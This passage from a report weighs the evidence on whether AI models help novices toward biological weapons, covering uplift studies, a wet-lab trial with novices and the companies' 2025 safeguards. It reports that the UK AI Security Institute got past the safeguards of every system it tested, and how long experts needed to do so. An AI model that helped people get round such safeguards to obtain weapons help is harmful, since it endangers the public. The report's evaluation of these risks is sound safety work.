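Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10 percent succeed with the internet alone, the odds are 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 0.52 with AI, which is a success rate of 34 percent. If 40 percent succeed with the internet alone, the rate with AI would be 76 percent. The UK AI Security Institute gave neither the underlying rates nor the number of participants, so a reader can't tell which example is closer. The whole interval is well above 1, so chance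 is unlikely to explain the difference.

In February 2026 a study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, pointed the same way. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they sometimes beat experts. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, drew attention to the rates behind the multiple, which it gave as 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it. Most answers were still wrong. (Those two rates give a ratio of 3.4, so the published figure presumably includes a statistical adjustment.)

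In 2023 the department could not tell whether AI added anything to web search. By early 2026, tests had shown that it could add a great deal for written tasks in biology. The Amazon study illustrates that the result varies with the model, the subject and the standard of proof.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Written answers can't show whether a beginner would succeed in the laboratory. The largest public attempt to find out is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

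For eight weeks, the participants spent four hours each weekday on five tasks modelled on the steps scientists take to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a procedure or taught them how to use the equipment. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

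Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group:

Uplift = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points

There were only nine successes in all, too few to show much about whether AI helped or hindered. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it from 6.6 to about 17 percent. The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They calculated afterwards that a trial like theirs would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

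The results for individual tasks were more favourable to AI. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended almost every session, but that comparison is less reliable because the people who kept attending may have differed between the groups. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

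The researchers then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is better treated as tentative. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the results suggest "a positive trend", without a significant advantage on the most demanding measure.

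The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. On average, specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group to finish the core tasks. Several then lowered their estimates of the danger somewhat, according to a member of the trial team writing for METR (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, forecasters would associate that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

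The UK AI Security Institute sounded more impressed by its own laboratory work. It reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It did not publish figures or compare these novices with people using only the internet. The heavier users may have succeeded because they were more determined, and in the Active Site trial heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells.

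### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

Some novices in the Active Site trial could consult OpenAI's o3 and several other leading models. METR noted that o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about failed experiments in the virologists' own specialities. The novices with these models still finished the core tasks no more often than novices with a search engine.

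The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A written test measures how well a model answers clear questions, usually written by experts. A laboratory trial measures how much better people do with the model than without it. That also depends on whether they ask the right questions, recognise bad answers and can carry out good ones, and on how much they could have learned elsewhere. In the trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although models had become good at diagnosing problems from images. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

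Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation, since a video can demonstrate a technique that text describes badly, but the models' own mistakes also mattered. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the trial's chat logs and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but the notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, so only 29 people had attempted the laboratory step with a plan that could have worked. Because only 12 of the 56 succeeded, the original count had made the practical work look like the obstacle.

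| How to count | Successes | People who could have succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested the right materials | 12 | 56 | 21% |
| Used the right materials and method | 12 | 29 | 41% |

The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have brought everyone up to 41 percent. The reanalysis also doesn't estimate uplift. But it affects how long the trial will remain reassuring, because developers can correct a model's errors more easily than a user's clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. They thought a new trial could find more uplift.

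Others at SecureBio doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But very few participants completed the core tasks, which suggests that inexperience is a barrier, at least for beginners with eight weeks.

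Written tests are most useful when a model does badly. A model with less knowledge than an expert probably can't replace one, and AI companies used to rely on this to help rule out danger. A high score shows that the knowledge is available, but not how much anyone gains from it. A laboratory trial measures that gain, but only for the participants and models it includes. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, and METR proposed running a new trial about every six months to keep up. Trials with trained scientists would be harder to organise, but without them the best laboratory evidence is about the people least likely to succeed.

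### The safeguards of 2025

Two of the companies whose models were in the trial had already tightened their safeguards. Anthropic activated what it called AI Safety Level 3 when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The measures included tighter security against theft of the model, and programs that check conversations as they happen and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

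Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for these protections, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It did have some evidence of uplift from its own small planning test, in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. The test assessed only written plans, and Anthropic did not treat it as proof that a novice could make a weapon. GO-Science later claimed that AI systems had been found to increase the risk of severe misuse. It based this claim on Anthropic's announcement alone, and so presented a precaution as a finding.

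OpenAI took a similar course. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios in June 2025 that the company expected some successors of o3 to reach the "high" risk category in its safety framework. In July it applied the safeguards for that category to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, although it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had already said that it did not think it acceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing its safeguards.

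In 2025 both companies acted because they could not rule out serious uplift. The trial result, released in February 2026, doesn't show that they were wrong. Its range of uncertainty was wide, and the trial tested what models with their filters off could do for a novice. METR concluded that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, since building and testing them takes months.

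The UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards in every system it tested. But the time experts needed to get past the biological safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The institute expected a novice to need far longer. Safeguards were weaker in other subjects, and weakest in open models.

### The 2023 statements against the later evidence

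Five statements in the 2023 papers are specific enough to compare with these results. None has turned out to be false, but two are so hard to test that this is only weak evidence for them.

| Statement in October 2023 | Paper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The impact of current systems is "still limited" | Discussion paper | Supported for biology |
| Near-future AI has the potential to increase dual-use science capabilities | Discussion paper | Supported |
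| Companies' safeguards vary in effectiveness | Security assessment | Supported |
| Any rise in risk from faster progress in biotechnology will likely come after 2025 | Security assessment | Untestable |
| Physical supply chains will almost certainly remain an impediment to 2025 | Security assessment | Untestable |

The RAND and OpenAI studies tested models of the kind the department was describing, and neither found a significant advantage over the internet. These results support the first statement only moderately, because both studies were too small to rule out a modest effect. They also covered only biology. There was no comparable test for chemical weapons in 2023, and the later Amazon study used a newer model.

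The second statement has held up well as a claim about what AI can do. Within about two years, models went from what the department had called "some ability" at troubleshooting to beating people with doctorates, and novices with AI far outperformed novices with a search engine on written biology tasks. It is much less certain that the danger has grown to match. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND itself, argued that models could already guide a motivated person towards a weapon, but it relied on examples of models' answers and had no control group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a survey from September 2026, still described the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed.

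Officials have also worded their warnings carefully. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). A month earlier Anthropic had published five cases of concerning biological research with Claude. Gounder (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic report* that the users were scientists, and a trial of novices would reveal little about what AI adds to scientists' work.

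The security assessment was right about safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that they differed greatly between companies, subjects, and open and closed models, even among recent releases.

The fourth statement placed any increase in risk from biotechnology beyond 2025. In mid-2025, slightly earlier than forecast, the companies began to say they could not rule out serious uplift. But being unable to rule out a risk does not mean it has risen, and nobody has measured the risk itself in either period.

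Supply chains are the hardest to judge, because none of these studies tested whether people could get materials from real suppliers. Active Site supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory. The OpenAI and Amazon exercises covered acquiring materials, but only on paper. MITRE (2024), a US non-profit that advises the federal government, agreed with the security assessment that a lack of materials, equipment and tacit knowledge would hinder most people who tried to use AI for biotechnology. This is another expert judgement, and it may draw on much the same reasoning. To find out whether AI makes materials easier to obtain, researchers would have to measure how far people get with real suppliers, with and without a model's help.
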